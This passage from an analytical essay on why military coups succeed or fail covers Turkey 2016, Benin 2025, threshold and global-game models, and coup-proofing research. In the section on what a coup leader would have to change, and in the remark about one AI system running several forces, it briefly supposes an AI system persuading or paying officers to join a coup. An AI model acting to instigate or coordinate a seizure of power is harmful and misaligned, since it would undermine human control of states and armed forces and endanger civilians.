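The Turkish plotters fell well short of this standard. *Turkey* (Esen and Gumuscu 2017), a detailed account of the night, dates the start of the coup to about 10 p.m. on 15 July, when jets flew over Ankara and tanks stopped traffic on the bridges in Istanbul. An hour later the prime minister called it an insurrection on a news network. The plotters issued a statement through the state broadcaster in the name of a "Peace at Home Council", without naming a leader. Just after midnight, President Erdoğan appeared by video call on the private channel CNN Türk and urged citizens to gather in public squares.

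Rabinowitz lists CNN Türk among the outlets the plotters took over, as evidence that controlling the media was not enough. But the plotters raided it only after Erdoğan had spoken, so they never controlled what the country heard. Singh told On the Media that such control was easier when governments had a monopoly on broadcasting, before satellite and cable. Orbach thinks that it is nearly impossible in a modern country, and that Singh's emphasis on the broadcast is therefore dated.

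The battle view also explains the failure. Luttwak says the plotters broke his first rule, to seize the head of government before doing anything else, and then failed to neutralise the forces outside the plot. He puts the plotters' strength at fewer than 2,000. They raided Erdoğan's hotel on the coast after he had left, and a DW commentary argues that the coup might have gone quite differently if the team had arrived a few minutes earlier. The government later arrested 151 of the country's 358 generals and admirals, which would suggest a much larger plot, but it was purging its opponents at the time, so the arrests may be weak evidence of who took part.

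Esen and Gumuscu give the best evidence for the election view. They argue that popular resistance was instrumental in defeating the coup and that no earlier Turkish coup had met such resistance. Erdoğan's party, the AKP, had about 10 million members. Its office in Mamak, a district of Ankara, reached 105,000 of them within half an hour, and thousands of people blocked the gate of the army base and kept its tanks inside. All three opposition parties in parliament condemned the coup, although they had long accused Erdoğan of authoritarian rule.

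A crowd can defeat a coup in several ways. The people outside the Mamak base and the roughly 6,000 trucks and earthmovers that local authorities deployed in Istanbul were physical obstacles, which fits the battle view. Singh's view fits the television footage of crowds, which showed undecided officers that the coup was in trouble. Some soldiers laid down their weapons because they would not fire on civilians, which is closest to what Finer would expect. Esen and Gumuscu mention all of these effects but cannot measure them separately. They say only that the crowds possibly led many cautious officers to stay out.

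The crowd was also unrepresentative of the public. In a survey taken in Istanbul eleven days later, 83% of those who went out before Erdoğan's appeal and 90% of those who went out after it had voted for his party in the last election. A party with a large, disciplined following can fill the streets even in a divided country. The opposition's stand probably mattered in a different way, by leaving the plotters without any political ally who could make their takeover look normal.

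The events of that night fit the disputed suggestion that the leaders of a failing coup fight on while their followers look for a way out. The plotters escalated as they lost ground, bombing the parliament building, and the dead included 173 civilians and 62 police officers. Meanwhile, hundreds of soldiers surrendered.

All three views therefore predict the coup's failure, so Turkey is a weak test of any of them. The record of events is also poor. RUSI, a British defence research institute, blamed the failure on the plotters' lack of a communications strategy, but warned that full and accurate details were unlikely to emerge soon because the government's survival depended on its own version of events.

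### Benin, December 2025

Early on 7 December 2025, members of Benin's special forces attacked the homes of President Patrice Talon and senior officers. They seized the national television station, where soldiers calling themselves the Military Committee for Refoundation, led by Lieutenant Colonel Pascal Tigri, announced that they had removed Talon and suspended the constitution. Beninese ministers said the signal had been cut for several minutes (Oso, Nnorom and colleagues, *Democracy Survives*, 2025).

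The plotters did not capture Talon. *African Coups and the Elite-Forces Trap* (Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes, 2026) reports that the plotters then took senior generals hostage, apparently to force negotiations. Loyal forces regained control the same day.

They had foreign help. The Nigerian presidency said it sent fighter jets at Benin's request to help dislodge the plotters from the television station and from a military camp where they had "regrouped", and Nigerian ground troops followed. Vanguard's *Benin jails around 30 people, mostly soldiers, over foiled coup attempt* (2025), an AFP report, mentions French special forces, while International IDEA's *Government foils coup attempt amid election preparations* (2025) mentions only French intelligence assistance. Neighbouring countries had not responded militarily to other West African coups since 2020, according to The African Mirror's *Benin's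 failed coup*.

The battle view explains this case well. The president escaped, outside forces arrived, and Luttwak's condition that the country be free from foreign control was not met. Singh's theory explains little about the Nigerian pilots, who were following another president's orders rather than predicting which side their comrades would join. It can still explain what Beninese officers did, but we do not know how many units were undecided when the jets arrived. If the plotters had already regrouped by then, as the Nigerian statement implies, the coup may have been failing before the air strikes.

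Benin's failed coup offers little evidence for the election view. The plotters had grievances to appeal to, since the electoral commission had disqualified the leading opposition candidate for president two months earlier and soldiers in the north were angry about their losses to jihadist groups. But the coup collapsed within hours, before the public had much chance to show which side it supported.

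In June 2026 a Beninese lieutenant colonel appeared in court for writing "Congratulations Mr. President" to Tigri in a WhatsApp group that included several other officers. According to his testimony, reported by Benin Web TV (2026), he was on terrible terms with Tigri, who considered him a Talon loyalist. On the morning of the coup attempt, he tried to phone two generals and got no answer. Then he saw an armoured vehicle parked in his street, decided that the coup had succeeded, and feared that Tigri had sent men to arrest or kill him. He sent the message at about 9 a.m., before the interior minister announced that the coup had failed.

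If this is true, an officer publicly sided with a man he disliked because he thought that man had won. The other officers in the group could see his message, which may have made the coup look stronger to them, as Singh would predict. But the lieutenant colonel was defending himself against a criminal charge and had good reason to say that he was afraid rather than sympathetic. He also committed no troops. The armoured vehicle suggests that a visible threat of force may have convinced him as much as any broadcast did.

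### Which observations would tell the accounts apart

Coups in which the plotters have force, popularity and a convincing message, or lack all three, cannot settle the dispute. Situations in which the three views predict different behaviour are more useful.

| Situation | If force decides | If support decides | If expectations decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plotters hold the capital, but a rival leader keeps contradicting them on air | The coup usually succeeds | The more popular side wins | The coup is in danger |
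| Officers who dislike the plotters hear a believable claim that the coup has won | They resist if they have the troops to do it | They resist or refuse to serve | They stand aside or join |
| A false report of victory spreads and someone then corrects it | Little changes until troops move | Few officers change sides | Officers change sides, then change back |

Moscow in 1991 is close to the first situation, and the plotters lost. This counts against a simple version of the battle view, though Yeltsin was also more popular than the plotters. Germany in 1944 resembles the third situation, because some officers wavered when they heard the conspirators' claims and abandoned the conspirators after Goebbels spoke. But Goebbels's news was that Hitler was alive, which mattered both to officers loyal to Hitler and to those who only wanted to be on the winning side.

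A cleaner test would compare units in the same army, some of which heard a broadcast and some of which didn't, perhaps because a transmitter failed. If the units were otherwise alike and only those that heard it changed sides, neither their firepower nor their politics could easily explain the difference. Researchers would need to know when each commander heard the news and what he did next, preferably from radio logs or messages sent at the time, since officers have strong reasons to distort their later accounts. Benin's trials may produce some of this evidence, but Tigri fled, and *Bénin : la traque des suspects du putsch manqué se poursuit* (Tognon, 2026) reported that the army was still circulating its list of wanted suspects in July 2026.

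## How the decision to join is modelled

The two colonels choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. In a real coup some units move first, and others can watch them before deciding. The simplest models of this process give each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must join before he will.

### Thresholds

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, took the idea from Schelling's studies of residential segregation and applied it to riots, strikes and the spread of rumours. Joining a riot gets safer as the riot grows, because the police are less likely to catch any one person. A reckless person will break a window alone, while a cautious one may wait until 80% of the crowd has joined.

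Suppose an army has ten battalions with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The first commander joins the coup without waiting for anyone. The second, whose threshold is 1, then joins, and the third joins once those two have. The rest follow in the same way until all ten battalions have joined.

If the second commander's threshold is raised from 1 to 2, the first battalion moves, nobody is willing to be second, and the coup ends with one battalion. Nine of the ten thresholds are unchanged, and the average has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. An observer would probably call the original army rebellious and the altered one loyal. Granovetter used a crowd of 100 to make the same point, and warned against inferring what people want from what the group does.

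The economist Timur Kuran used thresholds in *Now Out of Never* (1991) to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised nearly everyone. People under a repressive government hide what they think, so nobody can observe their thresholds. Officers under a suspicious ruler have the same reason to hide theirs, so an army close to revolt may look content.

Chance also affects how many people join. Granovetter imagined a city in which every threshold from 0% to 99% is equally common, and drew crowds of 100 from it at random. A crowd that matched the city exactly would all riot. But 37% of random crowds contain nobody willing to start, and another 14% contain one such person but nobody willing to go second. So in about half of random crowds, at most one person riots. Similarly, a coup's outcome could depend on which officers were on duty that night.

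Friends can change the result too. Suppose a man has a threshold of 50%, and 48 of the 100 people in a crowd have joined. If he counts everyone equally, he stays out. If he gives friends twice the weight of strangers, and 15 of his 20 friends in the crowd have joined, he sees the equivalent of 63 people out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. Friendships can also keep a riot from spreading. In Granovetter's simulations, adding them to the crowd in which everyone would otherwise have rioted usually left only one rioter.

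### The S-shaped curve

In most groups, few people have very low or very high thresholds and many have middling ones. If *F*(x) is the share of officers whose threshold is x or lower, it therefore follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then flattening as x increases. If 30% of officers have joined, the share willing to be in the coup at the next step is *F*(30%). The coup grows when *F* is above the share that has already joined, shrinks when it is below, and settles when the two are equal.

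An S-shaped curve can have three such resting points. The ones near the bottom and near the top are stable. The middle one is a tipping point, because a coup with slightly less support collapses and one with slightly more keeps gaining support. Schelling drew smooth curves like this at about the same time as Granovetter, and his main finding, according to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, was that the same group may have several resting points.

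For example, suppose officers' thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the coup starts with no support, it attracts fewer than 1% of officers. The tipping point is a little above 14%. If 14% joined, only 13.6% would have thresholds that low, so a few would back out, then more, until almost nobody was left. If 15% joined, the share would rise to 16%, 18%, 24%, 48% and then 99%.

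Granovetter modelled a crowd of 100 in which each person joins a riot once a certain number of others have joined. He kept the average of that number at 25 and varied only the spread. As the spread widened, the number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. A wider spread means more people are willing to move early, so an army whose officers disagree sharply about the ruler may be more dangerous to him than one whose officers all dislike him moderately.

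Threshold models assume that people can see how many others have joined. In Granovetter's model, people respond to what others have already done, which he considered an advantage over game theory. But a commander in the first hours of a coup usually cannot count the battalions that have joined, so he has to guess how many will. A false report that 15% of the army has joined could start the same cascade as a true one.

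### A coup as a global game

Economists model this guessing with global games, which are coordination games in which each player has a slightly different, imperfect reading of the facts. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced the idea in 1993. *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) sets out a standard version and applies it to currency crises, bank runs and revolutions. Applied to a coup, the model works as follows.

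1. The regime has a strength, θ (theta), which is the share of officers who must join to bring it down. If θ is 0.4, the coup needs 40% of them.
2. All officers choose at once whether to join. Call the share who join *A*. The coup succeeds if *A* is at least θ.
3. An officer who joins a successful coup gains *b*, one who joins a failed coup loses *k*, and one who stays out gets 0.
4. No officer knows θ exactly. Each has a private reading of it, equal to θ plus an error of his own.

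Without the fourth step, any θ between 0 and 1 would allow the same two outcomes as the colonels' game, in which either everyone joins or nobody does. The private readings remove one of them. An officer whose reading is extremely low thinks the regime will fall even if nobody joins, so he joins whatever he expects of others. An officer with a slightly higher reading can work out that those officers will join, which makes joining attractive to him too. The same reasoning runs downwards from officers whose readings are so high that they would never join. If the private readings are precise enough, the two chains of reasoning meet at a single cutoff, and officers join only if their readings are below it.

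To find the strongest regime that a coup can topple, we look at the officer whose reading is exactly at the cutoff. He is indifferent between joining and staying out. Officers with lower readings join, so he needs to know how many of them there are.

When private readings are very precise, he knows θ almost exactly, but he has no idea whether his own small error is higher or lower than his colleagues' errors. In an army of 100 officers, he is as likely to have the lowest reading as the fiftieth or the highest. From where he stands, every value of *A* from 0% to 100% is therefore equally likely. Writing θ\* for the strongest regime that can fall, the chance that *A* reaches θ\* is 1 − θ\*. Since he is indifferent,

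(1 − θ\*) × *b* − θ\* × *k* = 0, which gives θ\* = *b* / (*b* + *k*).

With *b* = 1 and *k* = 3, θ\* is 25%, so a coup succeeds only against a regime that a quarter of the officers or fewer could topple. θ\* rises to 50% if the loss *k* falls to 1, and drops to 10% if *k* rises to 9.

Suppose 40% of officers could bring down a regime. Everyone joins when the loss is 1, but nobody joins when it is 3, although every officer would be better off if they all did. The colonels' payoffs were also 1 and 3, and each needed to be more than 75% sure that the other would join. The officer at the cutoff needs the same 75% chance of success, which he has only if θ\* is 25%.

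This result leaves much less room for persuasion than Singh's theory does. Once officers' readings are very precise, the regime's strength and the officers' payoffs determine the outcome, and a focal point or a confident general can change it only by changing one of those. But officers do not have very precise readings in the first hours of a coup. The result also implies that a coup attracts either everyone or no one, yet many failed coups had real support, so in practice the errors in officers' readings must be large enough to matter.

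### Why public news counts for more than its accuracy

When officers have imperfect information about how much support a coup needs, public news has an outsized effect. Suppose an officer's private contacts suggest the coup needs 60% of the army, while a public report suggests only 20%. If he thinks the two sources are equally accurate and has no other information, his best estimate is 40%.

The officer also has to guess what a colleague thinks. The colleague heard the same report of 20%, and the officer expects the colleague's private contacts to suggest about 40%, because that is his own best estimate. He therefore expects the colleague's estimate to be 30%. By the same arithmetic, he expects the colleague to put the officer's estimate at 25%. The public report gets half the weight in the officer's view of the regime, three-quarters in his guess at the colleague's estimate, and seven-eighths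 in his guess at the colleague's guess about him.

So an officer may act on honest news that he doubts, much as the colonels acted on a broadcast they knew was false. Tyson and Smith, in *Dual-Layered Coordination and Political Instability*, find that this applies even to people with excellent private information. Their model has two groups, one that wants to bring the regime down and one that wants to keep it, and for members of both, acting is worthwhile only if others act too. Public news shifts the behaviour of both groups by the same amount, even if one is much better informed. A loyal officer who knows that the regime is strong may still desert it after bad public news, because he is unsure that less informed people will stay loyal. They conclude that a ruler cannot secure his supporters' loyalty by telling them the regime is strong unless his opponents receive similar information.

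Very precise public information has a further effect, which is to bring back the two outcomes that private readings had removed. Angeletos and colleagues give the exact condition. Let α be the precision of what everyone knows in common at the start, and β the precision of each private reading, where precision means one divided by the variance of the error. The game has a single outcome, whatever the common belief happens to be, if and only if

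β ≥ α² / 2π.

Because α is squared, private information has to improve much faster than public information for the condition to keep holding. If public information about θ is typically off by 20 percentage points, the condition holds as long as private readings are typically off by no more than about 10 points. If the public error falls to 10 points, the private error has to fall to about 2.5.

When the condition fails, some common beliefs about the regime would let officers either all expect the coup to succeed or all expect it to fail, and be right either way. Singh's account best fits this situation, in which officers have poor private information and share one conspicuous public source. If officers can telephone trusted friends in every garrison, the outcome depends more on the regime's actual strength.

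The public signal can also come from citizens rather than the plotters or the government. Casper and Tyson (2014), in *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat*, model street protest as a signal to elites who are considering a coup. A large crowd publicly combines what many citizens know about the regime. Casper and Tyson show that elites "overreact" to protests because protests are public, and their data suggest that protests do more to encourage coups where the media are free. This makes sense if free media make each officer surer that his colleagues have also seen the crowd.

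Free media can also work against plotters. Boleslavsky, Shadmehr and Sonin argue in *Media Freedom in the Shadow of a Coup* that informed citizens may protest to restore a ruler whom officers have removed, citing Turkey in 2016 as an example. But citizens may also take the coup as evidence that the ruler was bad, since officers know him better than the public does and have more reason to remove a bad one. In the paper's model, officers sometimes exploit this by deposing a good ruler, expecting the public to think he was bad.

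All these models assume that public news may contain errors but is not deliberately misleading. However, plotters who claim victory on the air have an obvious reason to lie, and officers who understand this should discount what they hear.

### What a failed coup teaches

Officers also learn from whether earlier coups succeeded. Angeletos and colleagues model a regime that can be attacked repeatedly. If it survives the first attack, it becomes common knowledge that θ is above a certain level. Officers now know the regime won't fall by itself, so each will join only if he expects others to. From then on, one possible outcome is that nobody attacks again, and if officers learn nothing new, that is the only possible outcome.

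In this model, new private information can make a second attack possible after a first one fails. The larger the failed attack, the more new information is needed. The regime goes through calm periods, when no attack can happen, and dangerous periods, when an attack is possible but not certain. From the regime's strength, we may be able to predict whether it will eventually fall, but not when or after how many attempts.

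*Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little, 2017) presents a theory in which officers may refrain from rebelling once a regime has survived its first period, however dissatisfied they become, because each expects the others to refrain. This helps explain why new regimes are especially prone to coups. It also means that conditions that would be expected to make coups more likely may have no clear effect among regimes that survive their early turmoil.

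Damiba's quick overthrow in Burkina Faso fits Little's theory as well as it fits Singh's. In Little's theory, officers learn how strong a particular regime is, and that lesson becomes much less useful when a new regime replaces it, whereas in Singh's they learn what usually happens to coups in their country. The two theories could be tested in a country where several coups have failed and a new government then takes office peacefully. Officers there would probably be more willing to try again if Little's theory is right than if Singh's is.

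The models also clarify Rabinowitz's objection that officers may blame a failed coup on incompetent plotters. If a regime survives a rising by 2% of its officers, the others learn only that toppling it takes more than 2%. Surviving a rising by 30% is much stronger evidence that the regime is hard to topple.

### An attempt to estimate the model

Until recently, most research on coups as global games was theoretical or tested particular predictions. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, working paper, July 2026) estimates the whole game from data on actual coups. It uses the Cline Center's records for about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021, which cover 10,764 country-years. At least one coup was attempted in 839 of them, and an attempt succeeded in 376.

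In the first stage of their model, a coup attempt occurs whenever its average benefit to participants is positive. In the second, the global game determines whether the attempt succeeds. Baker and colleagues let a country's income, growth, political institutions and other characteristics influence the benefit of a coup, the strength of the regime or both, and they look for the values that best fit the record. They cannot observe *k*, so they set it to 1 everywhere, which makes *b* the benefit of success relative to the cost of failure.

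To separate benefit from strength, they need something that affects only one of them. They assume that coup-proofing, the measures a ruler takes to make coups less likely to be tried or to succeed, affects how well a regime withstands a coup but not what participants would gain from it. Missing data on these characteristics reduce the sample to 5,076 country-years, 398 of which had coup attempts.

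The estimates for benefits are fairly clear. Coups are less attractive in countries that are richer, faster-growing and more democratic, and under regimes that have lasted longer. Protests make them more attractive. The estimates for regime strength are much less certain, because they rest only on country-years with a coup attempt. Growth and income have no clear effect on strength, which partly agrees with Singh's finding about growth. But in the raw data, income per person shrank by about 2% on average in years with successful coups and was roughly flat in years with failed ones.

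Regimes with more coup-proofing appear weaker, the opposite of the expected effect. In a simulation that increases coup-proofing everywhere, the number of successful coups rises from 173 to about 200. Baker and colleagues suggest that rulers adopt these measures because they are in danger. The estimate is therefore weak evidence about whether coup-proofing works.

They also estimate how noisy officers' private readings of the regime's strength are. In the simplest version, an officer's typical error is about as large as the typical difference in strength between regimes, so he would know only moderately more about his own regime than he could guess from regimes in general. The error is still easily small enough for the game to have a single outcome.

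To test how much information matters, Baker and colleagues raise an index of its reliability by one standard deviation. The total number of coup attempts cannot change, because attempts in their model depend only on benefits. The number that succeed barely rises, from 173 to 173.4, but the number of widely supported coups that fail drops from three to about one. Better information mostly keeps people from joining a losing side, though three events are too few to support much of a conclusion.

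The simulation improves each person's private reading of the regime's strength, whereas Singh's plotters broadcast one public claim about who is winning, so this result does not count for or against Singh.

The estimates of noise have a more basic weakness because they depend on how many people joined each coup, which nobody has recorded. The researchers instead assume that coups labelled conspiracies attracted less than 10% of potential participants and that coups labelled popular attracted more than 90%. All 198 conspiracies failed. The Cline Center lists conspiracies separately from coups that were carried out or openly attempted, so the label probably reflects the failure itself and is poor evidence of how many people took part.

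The first stage of the model is also hard to accept because it assumes that people attempt a coup whenever they would benefit from success, however strong the regime is. Real plotters mostly stay quiet when they expect to lose, so the regime's strength should affect whether they make an attempt. If it does, some of what the model attributes to low benefits may be the deterrent effect of strong regimes. Baker and colleagues say that their estimates do not establish causes and that their simulations are only illustrative.

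Laboratory experiments test the theory more directly, because researchers can set the payoffs and control what each player knows. Baker and colleagues cite two. Heinemann (2024) found only limited support for the outcomes that global games predict. Helland and colleagues (2021) found that models of limited reasoning often explained the players' behaviour better. In these models, each player thinks only a few steps ahead and assumes others think one step fewer.

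The difference could be large in a coup. Suppose that *b* is 1 and *k* is 3, so that the strongest regime that falls in the global game is one that 25% of officers could topple. An officer who thinks only one step ahead might start by assuming that half of his colleagues will join. If he can judge the regime's strength precisely, he will then join against any regime that clearly needs less than half. A colleague who expects everyone to reason like him will do the same, and the limit rises to about 50%. But if both officers start by assuming that everyone will obey as usual, neither joins against any regime that needs help to fall. The choices of people who reason this way depend heavily on their starting assumption, which a broadcast or a senior general's name could change. However, laboratory players risk small sums, and officers facing execution may think harder.

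### What a leader would have to change

None of these models includes a leader. In them, a person or AI system that wanted officers to join a coup could affect the outcome only by changing what the officers expect to gain or lose, how much support the coup needs, or what the officers believe about one another.

In the earlier example, 40% of officers could topple the regime, with a gain of 1 and a loss of 3. A leader could raise θ\* from 25% to the 40% needed by doubling the gain to 2 or halving the loss to 1.5. Both depend on trust. Officers value a promised promotion only if they think the new rulers will honour it, and they count on protection after a failed coup only if they think someone could still provide it.

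A leader who cannot change officers' payoffs has to change their beliefs, and the least informed officers are the easiest to persuade. The message has to reach them publicly, and each must think that the others will take it seriously. A well-known general can usually count on this. An AI system might be able to offer officers money or accurate information about the regime, but each would still have to judge whether his colleagues would trust an offer from a machine.

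## How rulers stop officers from converging

A ruler can influence the same payoffs and beliefs that a coup leader has to change. Much coup-proofing makes it harder for an officer to predict that his colleagues will join a coup, without changing what officers think of the ruler.

Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999) studied how the regimes of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria protected themselves. Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970, the last of which brought Hafez al-Asad to power. Asad still ruled when Quinlivan wrote, as did Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president since 1979, although both had lost wars. Quinlivan found that the three regimes shared five practices. They gave the most sensitive posts to people tied to the ruler by family, tribe or religion, kept a second army beside the regular one, and ran several security agencies that watched the army and one another. They also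 trained regular officers well in technical skills, and they spent heavily on all of this.

### The link each measure breaks

**Parallel forces.** Some rulers guard against coups by keeping several armed forces outside one another's command, a practice called counterbalancing. Saudi Arabia has a regular army, mostly near its borders, and a National Guard whose main garrisons lie between that army and the capital. The Guard recruits from tribes that stood by the kingdom's founder during a revolt in 1929. According to Quinlivan, a parallel force has to be able to fight disloyal troops near the capital, but it need not be able to win a civil war, and it should have the same kinds of weapons as the army so that officers take it into account.

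With such a force in place, a coup can fail even if both colonels join. In the two-colonel game, each colonel joins only if he thinks success is more than 75% likely. If the first colonel thinks the second is 80% likely to join, he joins too. Now suppose the coup also needs a presidential guard to stand aside, and the first colonel thinks that is 80% likely. If the two chances are independent, the coup has a 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% chance of success, so he stays in barracks. A second guard force with the same odds would lower the chance to about 51%.

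**Separate chains of command.** Quinlivan thinks a parallel force should report to the ruler through a channel outside the defence ministry. A general can then summon the army's commanders, as one did in Ghana in 1978, but he has no authority to summon the parallel force's, so no single meeting can show all the commanders that they agree. The separation can be extreme. Iraq's chief of staff later said he had not known about the 1990 invasion of Kuwait when the Republican Guard, Saddam's parallel army, carried it out. The protection would disappear if the separate chains converged, for instance if one AI system ran several forces.

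Rulers can make it harder for officers to converge by rotating them. An officer who has just arrived does not know whether his men will follow him or what the commander of the next battalion thinks. He has little reason to think the chance of support is far from one half, and at one half a cautious colonel stays out of a coup. *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force* (Powell 2014) gives the example of Muammar Qaddafi, who kept rotating commanders unexpectedly even while Libya was at war with Chad.

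Informers make it dangerous for a plotter to sound people out. Iraq's Military Security Service had about 5,000 staff, enough to put agents at every level of every formation. When an officer hears a colleague criticise the ruler, the colleague may be testing him, so the safe reply is a loyal one. Two officers who both want the ruler gone may each conclude that the other is loyal. Having several agencies also pushes informers to report plots, because an agency that stays quiet about one risks a rival reporting it.

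Limits on meetings and communications stop officers' private willingness to join a coup from becoming common knowledge. Powell observes that rulers who fear coups keep their forces from training together. Saddam restricted contact between units and limited their training until the war with Iran forced him to change course.

**Promoting officers for loyalty** changes what some officers want and what everyone else expects of them. A ruler can rarely fill a whole army this way. Asad relied on his fellow Alawites, a religious minority of about 12% of Syrians. Quinlivan calculates that if every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, they would have numbered 13.7 per 1,000 Syrians, whereas keeping order by force in a conflict like Northern Ireland's might take 20. Rulers therefore reserve trusted people for the posts that matter most in a coup. An officer who knows that the ruler's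 relatives control the tank division nearest the palace expects it to stay loyal.

Rulers combine promotion by loyalty with purges. Purges remove suspects, and Jin, in *Coup-proofing* (2024), adds that they signal to other would-be plotters that the ruler can identify plotters. The signal could deter them even if the ruler had guessed and purged the wrong men.

Some coup-proofing has little to do with expectations. Generous pay and new equipment make officers less inclined to rebel, but they may also make the army more capable of it. Quinlivan argues that technical training makes officers more cautious, though it might seem to carry the same danger. In his account, a skilled officer who cannot be sure of neutralising the parallel force will plan to defeat it, and will want several times its strength before he starts.

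### Does counterbalancing confuse plotters or create opponents?

Political scientists disagree about why keeping several forces, known as counterbalancing, protects a ruler. Powell emphasises the difficulty of coordination, because conspirators have to win over or overpower more organisations, whose members distrust one another and have no habit of working together. He cites a source that gives a long list of special units and security organisations with overlapping duties under President Mobutu in Zaire. This obstacle arises mainly before the coup, so on this view counterbalancing should prevent attempts as well as defeat them.

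The political scientist Erica De Bruin argues in *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) that counterbalancing works mainly after a coup has begun, by giving some soldiers a reason to resist. A presidential guard exists to protect the ruler, so the new rulers would have good reason to disband it. They may promise to keep it, but nobody can hold them to the promise once they are in power, a difficulty economists call a commitment problem.

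Suppose an ordinary battalion commander will keep his post whoever governs. He loses nothing by standing aside and could lose his life by resisting, so he stands aside. A guard commander would lose his force and position if the coup succeeded without a fight, which we can score as a loss of 2. If he resists, he loses nothing if the coup fails and 3 if it succeeds. With a chance *q* of defeating the coup, his expected loss from resisting is 3(1 − *q*), which is less than 2 when *q* is above one-third. He will therefore resist at odds that would lead an ordinary commander to stand aside.

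In Singh's theory, a claim of victory works when most officers stand aside. A guard that shoots back gives other units visible evidence against that claim. De Bruin's mechanism therefore also works partly through expectations, but it starts with guards, for whom the coup is not mainly a coordination game.

De Bruin tested the two explanations on sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed. According to *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, The Strategy Bridge's review of her 2020 book, the threat of resistance was much more prominent in these cases than coordination problems. But coordination problems that stop a plot altogether leave no coup attempt to study, so studies of attempts tend to understate them.

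Both mechanisms appear in a stand-off in Damascus in 1984. President Asad was recovering from a serious illness and suspected that his brother Rifaat wanted to succeed him. Rifaat commanded the Defence Companies, a parallel force of four brigades that Asad had created to prevent coups. It was the largest such force in the capital. Asad countered it by reinforcing the Republican Guard with the Special Forces and part of an armoured division, and the two sides faced each other for more than a month. Rifaat could not present his succession as settled while other forces stood in the streets against it. Religious leaders reportedly told their followers to leave the Defence Companies. The confrontation ended when the brothers met and Rifaat accepted Asad's authority.

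### Attempts and successes

Quinlivan chose three regimes that had survived, so his cases cannot show whether coup-proofing was the reason. De Bruin makes this criticism of earlier research in general in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021). To address it, she recorded the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years, using more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, press reports and other sources. She noted who supervised each force, how it recruited, what weapons it had and where it was stationed. This let her identify the forces that could actually oppose the army, and she then compared rulers who fell with rulers who survived.

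She finds that coups succeed less often against rulers who counterbalance. Military strength does not seem to explain the result, because it correlates only weakly with both counterbalancing and coup success. But rulers who counterbalance do not face fewer attempts, and the risk of an attempt rises in the year after a ruler creates a new force outside the army.

De Bruin attributes the increase to soldiers' resentment of a new force that takes money and status that used to be theirs. Soldiers may also reason that a coup will be harder once the rival force has weapons and training. But rulers may create new forces because they are already in danger. Baker and colleagues suggested this about their own results, and De Bruin concedes that her data cannot rule it out.

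The kind of force a ruler builds up seems to matter. Soldiers overthrew Kwame Nkrumah in Ghana after he set up a presidential guard and Modibo Keita in Mali after he set up a popular militia. Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba built up paramilitary police and stayed in power. Across De Bruin's dataset, new militias and new intelligence services raise the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarised police have no statistically significant effect. The result for guards does not fit the Ghanaian case, so something else may better explain Nkrumah's fall.

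Other researchers get different results. Powell's *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012) used a worldwide sample from 1961 to 2000 and a statistical method that treats the decision to attempt a coup and its outcome as linked. Powell concluded that counterbalancing was effective, but Jin notes that this depends on the measure. The presence of paramilitary forces was associated with fewer attempts and fewer successes, but the number of ground forces able to fight had no significant relationship with either.

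Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, suspected that earlier work had missed a U-shaped relationship between how divided the armed forces are and the risk of a coup. They argued that division lowers the risk until there are about two equally strong organisations, and that further division may raise it. They reasoned that two matched forces deadlock, but a ruler with many small ones has no strong counterweight to any of them. Their data for 1975 to 1999 supported the argument for coup attempts but not for coup outcomes.

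| | Coup attempts | Success of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Powell (2012), paramilitary forces | Fewer | Less likely |
| Powell (2012), number of ground forces | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Böhmelt and Pilster | Fewer up to about two equal forces, then more | No clear effect |
| De Bruin | No fewer, and more after a ruler creates a new force | Less likely |

De Bruin thus finds the opposite pattern from Böhmelt and Pilster. The studies cover different periods and countries, and one counts equally strong forces while the other records which forces answer to someone outside the army. Until someone applies the different measures to the same coups, it would be unwise to rely heavily on any one of these results. A reviewer of De Bruin's book, in a journal of the Peace Research Institute Oslo, asked for this comparison and said his own work had left him "unimpressed" by counterbalancing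 as a way to prevent coups.

*The Myth of Coup-proofing*, a study of the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, reaches a similar view by looking at how long rulers stayed in power. It finds that sophisticated coup-proofing ends runs of coups and gives rulers more time, but that the overall risk of a coup remains high however long they last. The survivors Quinlivan studied may therefore have been less secure than they looked. More recent work has turned to when rulers act. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) asks how dictators manage to split up their armed forces when the army might retaliate, and treats timing as essential to the answer.

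### What rulers give up

The measures that keep officers from joining a coup also make it harder for them to fight a war together. Mobutu's air force accidentally bombed his own ground troops shortly before an invasion of the Shaba region. Libya's forces in Chad did not carry out a single tactical counterattack. In the 1973 war with Israel, Syria gave its new T-62 tanks to divisions held in the rear, including those that protected the regime. The initial assault went forward without the tanks, and they did not fight until Syria had lost the advantage of surprise.

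A ruler can undo some of his coup-proofing if he fears an enemy enough. In 1986, with Iran's army about 100 kilometres from Baghdad, Saddam reversed most of his. The Republican Guard grew from a single brigade at the start of the war with Iran to twenty-eight, and it fought well. To expand it, he had to recruit far beyond his home town and kin. After the 1991 Gulf War, he formed a Special Republican Guard, partly to protect himself from the ordinary one.

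Rulers usually fear a coup more than they fear a new rebellion. Powell (2017), in *Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict*, argues that a coup-proofed state often has excellent troops but will not send them away from the capital while it fears a coup. He tested this on authoritarian regimes from 1971 to 2011. Heavy coup-proofing was associated with a considerably higher likelihood of civil war where the risk of a coup was high, but made no difference where the risk was low.

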